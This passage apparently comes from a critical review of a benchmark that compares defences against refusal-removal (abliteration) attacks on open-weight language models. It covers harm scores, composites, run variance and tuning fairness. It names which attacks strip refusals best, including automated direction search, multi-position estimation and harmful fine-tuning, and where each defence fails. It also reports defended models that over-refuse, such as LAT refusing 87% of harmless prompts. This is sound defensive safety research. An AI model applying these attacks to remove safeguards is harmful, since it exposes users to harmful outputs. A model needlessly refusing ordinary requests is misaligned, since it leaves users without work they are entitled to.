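| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean harm | Worst harm | Lowest quality term | Retained MMLU | Composite | Worst-case composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.171 | 0.936 | 1.00 | 0.865 | 0.776 |
| ART | 0.351 | 0.598 | 0.942 | 0.99 | 0.607 | 0.376 |
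| Booster | 0.382 | 0.770 | 0.949 | 0.94 | 0.552 | 0.205 |
| LAT | 0.355 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.99 | 0.533 | 0.114 |
| None | 0.504 | 0.847 | 0.949 | 1.00 | 0.470 | 0.145 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.517 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 1.00 | 0.459 | 0.086 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.527 | 0.85 | 0.419 | 0.395 |
| ReFAT | 0.696 | 0.847 | 0.961 | 1.00 | 0.292 | 0.147 |

LAT shows why the two kinds of average can disagree. It nearly eliminated harm from prefilling (0.002) and did well against the offset attack (0.109), but harm under the automated search reached 0.862. On average LAT looks better than no defence, but an attacker who can try all five attacks will use the search, and against the search LAT does slightly worse than no defence.

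Mean harm describes how much of the range of attacks a defence covers, which is useful if different people attack in different ways. For an open-weight model the worst case matters more, since one successful edit can be shared. The reported worst case still somewhat understates the possible harm, because the researchers average each attack over its repeated runs before taking the maximum, whereas an attacker could rerun an attack and keep the best edit.

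The composite may also miss damage from an attack, because its harm scores come from attacked models but its quality scores appear to come from the defended model before the attack. If an attack breaks the model, the harm score falls and the quality scores stay the same. The choice of edit includes a penalty for damage, which makes this less likely. But the composite would still miss the kind of over-refusal that Merchan and colleagues saw only after abliteration.

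### The ranking

Across the eight models, INSEP comes first on both composites and on mean harm. AMRA's figures below cover seven models.

| Defence | Mean harm | Composite | Worst-case composite | Models with a lower composite than no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 |
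| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 |

Circuit breakers rank second on the composite measure, ART in the worst case and AMRA on harm alone. Every defence except the top-ranked one also did worse than no defence on at least two models, so a test on one or two models could easily have made it look either helpful or useless.

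On six of the eight models, at least one rival defence had lower mean harm than INSEP, but in each case the rival had damaged the model. LAT reached a mean harm of 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B by refusing 87% of harmless prompts. AMRA reached 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B, but only 17% of the model's replies addressed the question, and its MMLU score was 28.5%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

The composite doesn't always rank such models last. On Mistral-7B, circuit breakers won the worst-case comparison by 0.581 to 0.559, although only 62% of their replies were coherent. INSEP's replies were almost all coherent, but the offset attack reached a harm score of 0.373. Because the composite multiplies its terms, a given proportional loss of safety lowers the score as much as the same proportional loss of quality, but few people would want a chatbot that is incoherent more than a third of the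 time. A minimum quality standard, applied before ranking, would have excluded the circuit-breaker model.

### Why ReFAT did so badly

Yu and colleagues reported that ReFAT cut the success rate of direction ablation on Mistral-7B from 85.6% to 21.1%. In the new benchmark, average harm was higher for the ReFAT models than for the undefended ones (0.586 against 0.499), but the results differed between attacks.

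| Mean harm over eight models | Standard | Offset | Local directions | Automated search | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 |

ReFAT made models somewhat more resistant to the automated search, but less resistant to the other four attacks than they were with no defence. It still scores better than no defence on the worst-case composite because the automated search was the strongest attack on every undefended model.

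Phi-4 and Gemma-2-2B account for most of the overall gap between ReFAT and no defence. The standard attack scored only 0.097 and 0.121 on these two models undefended, but 0.819 and 0.570 after ReFAT training. The automated search reached about 0.84 on both undefended models, so their refusals were not hard to remove. Excluding these two models, mean harm is 0.591 with ReFAT and 0.566 without it. ReFAT still gives no overall protection, but the evidence that it makes models less safe is much weaker.

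The experiments also used different models. On Mistral-7B, the closest match, ReFAT lowered the harm score under the standard attack from 0.720 to 0.588, a far smaller improvement than in the original experiments. Yu and colleagues' attack reset the refusal component to its average on harmless prompts while the model was running, whereas Brugere and colleagues edited the weights permanently. Yu and colleagues also counted successful attacks, while the new benchmark averages a graded score. Any of these differences could change the size of the effect.

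I suspect the training matters more. Prefilling doesn't remove any direction, yet ReFAT raised harm under prefilling from 0.339 to 0.503, which suggests that the retrained models had become more willing to comply in general. In Yu and colleagues' models, by contrast, ReFAT reduced harmful replies even without an attack, from 41.1% to 5.8% on Mistral-7B and from 28.7% to 5.2% on Gemma-7B.

ReFAT has no public code, so Brugere and colleagues wrote their own version and replaced the original training set with data from two other collections. When they later tuned ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B, the search covered five settings but not the data, and the best result was still below the undefended model's.

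The main benchmark doesn't include a copy of the model given plain refusal training on the same data, which would show whether the data was at fault. Merchan and colleagues found that even fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on its own replies made its refusals easier to remove. Fine-tuning could have had a similar effect here, and removing the refusal direction during training could have been too weak to offset it.

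### How much the results vary between runs

Repeating both training and attack separates two sources of chance, but most earlier papers repeated neither.

AMRA's composite on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.416 over three training runs, with a standard error of 0.197. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean. That covers every possible score from 0 to 1, so these runs can't show whether AMRA is worse than no defence. The evidence for INSEP's lead on the same model is much stronger, because its interval of about 0.80 to 0.93 lies entirely above that of ART, the next best, at 0.48 to 0.73.

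A single run can give a misleading ranking of defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defences against harmful fine-tuning, RepNoise and BECON. On the first run, RepNoise had the lower harmful score after 20 passes through the attacker's data, 15.7 against 27.5. On the next two runs, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed close to 25.

RepNoise's own paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), had already reported this sensitivity to the random seed and gave it as the reason for leaving averages over runs out of the main results. With one seed, the method withstood three passes of harmful training at a certain learning rate, but with another it failed after a single pass at the same rate. An average would have made this instability clear to anyone considering the method.

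### None of the defences stopped fine-tuning

Brugere and colleagues also trained the defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. The table compares the result with that of the worst weight-editing attack.

| Llama-3.2-1B | Harm after fine-tuning | Worst harm after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
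| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 |

All seven defences scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four scored worse than it. Booster was one of those four, even though it was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't distinguish between the defences, and leave it out of the ranking. That is reasonable for a study of abliteration, but the lack of any difference matters to someone deciding whether to release a model. An attacker who can fine-tune gets nearly five times as much harm out of the INSEP model as one who only edits directions. The test used one small model and one training budget, but other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning is hard to stop. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences against fine-tuning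 on four models. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful after three passes of training than at release.

### Was the comparison fair to the other defences?

Brugere and colleagues designed the benchmark, wrote or ran the code for every rival defence and ranked their own method first. This is common in machine learning and doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes the details of the set-up important.

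#### Tuning

Brugere and colleagues ran the rival defences at what they call published defaults, though the term fits some of them only loosely. AMRA had no published default for the eight models in the benchmark, because Truong had chosen its settings by a separate search on each of two other models. ART had a published learning rate, but Brugere and colleagues judged it too low for the lighter form of training they used. They raised it on two models and kept it on the other six. They also ran ART alone, although Kuo and colleagues had proposed it as an addition to other defences.

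The comparison also favoured INSEP in some ways. Its developers chose its training prompts by comparing several collections on Llama-3.2-1B, scoring them partly on harm under the benchmark's own attacks. Rival defences were developed without access to that feedback. The researchers state that INSEP's default settings didn't come from their later search, which found better ones.

The search covered 100 versions each of INSEP and four rivals, all trained on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the best composite score among the three versions reported for each method. The last column applies the worst-case formula to those versions' published scores.

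| Method | Default composite | Best tuned composite | Worst harm when tuned | Worst-case composite when tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.949 | 0.055 | 0.93 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.459 | 0.763 | 0.824 | 0.16 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.446 | 0.51 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 | 0.713 | 0.26 |

Tuning raised the competing defences' composite scores by up to 0.33, which is more than INSEP's original lead over ART. None reached INSEP's default score of 0.864. But much of INSEP's lead in the main ranking may be due to settings that didn't suit these models.

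The search measured harm under only the offset attack and prefilling. As a result, the tuned circuit breakers kept harm below 0.02 under those two attacks, but harm still reached 0.824 under the standard attack.

AMRA looks much stronger in the worst case than in the main ranking. Only one of the three reported tuned INSEP models beats AMRA's worst-case composite of 0.73; the other two would score 0.66 and 0.63. All these figures come from single training runs, and AMRA's results varied enormously between runs before tuning, so deciding between the two defences would take repeated runs. The tuned AMRA model also refused 16.5% of harmless prompts and lost a tenth of its MMLU score.

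#### Training for the test

INSEP's loss trains the model to refuse after a compliant opening, which is the situation created by prefilling, one of the five attacks. ART also trains on harmful openings, but the other rivals have no equivalent term. The training and test openings differ, so the model couldn't have just memorised the test ones. Adding a similar term to ReFAT cut its prefilling harm on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.532 to 0.199, so rivals without such a term could have benefited from one.

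This had little effect on the ranking. With prefilling left out of the average, INSEP's composite over the eight models fell only from 0.799 to 0.789, and ART came second with 0.540, though ART moved narrowly ahead on Mistral-7B. INSEP's resistance to prefilling also doesn't come entirely from that term, because harm from prefilling on Qwen2.5-7B was still only 0.062 without it.

The contrast prompts raise a more serious concern. The attacks estimated their directions from prompts in the same four public collections that INSEP trained on, and Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that the attack and training prompts largely overlap. INSEP may therefore have learned to spoil only the estimate from these particular prompts. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B by estimating the direction from a collection outside INSEP's training data. The two groups became somewhat easier to separate, with an AUC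 of 0.65, but harm after the attack was 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. This is good evidence against the concern, but it comes from one small model.

#### Attacks that were missing

The weight-editing attacks in the main benchmark read activations only at the last token of the prompt, where INSEP's training reduces separability, whereas Arditi and colleagues' original method compares several positions. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacks search the last five positions on Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP's worst-case harm rose from 0.146 in the main results to 0.328. This was still lower than the harm with ART (0.538), circuit breakers (0.776) or no defence (0.795). Training INSEP on all five positions reduced its worst-case harm to 0.133, but took 500 steps instead of 150.

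No attack in the benchmark used numerical optimisation to find a new direction on the defended model. The weight-editing attacks re-estimated the difference in means for each defence, and the automated search chose its own edit but still relied on the difference in means. INSEP makes this estimate unreliable, which may be why the search was one of the weaker attacks against it. The attack that removes several local directions was the most successful on average.

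Merchan and colleagues' results are a reason to worry about this omission. Like INSEP, their mean matching brings the two averages together, and it lost nearly all its advantage when they fitted an attack to the defended model. INSEP may hold up better because it uses a different loss and chooses its prompts adversarially. Brugere and colleagues list attacks fitted to the defended model as untested, and they describe INSEP as making attacks harder.

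The evaluation also left out several defences, including DeepRefusal and extended-refusal training. *Decoy Direction Optimization* appeared only afterwards. INSEP's first place therefore doesn't show whether it beats a model trained on the same harmful prompts with longer refusals, which would be much simpler to produce.
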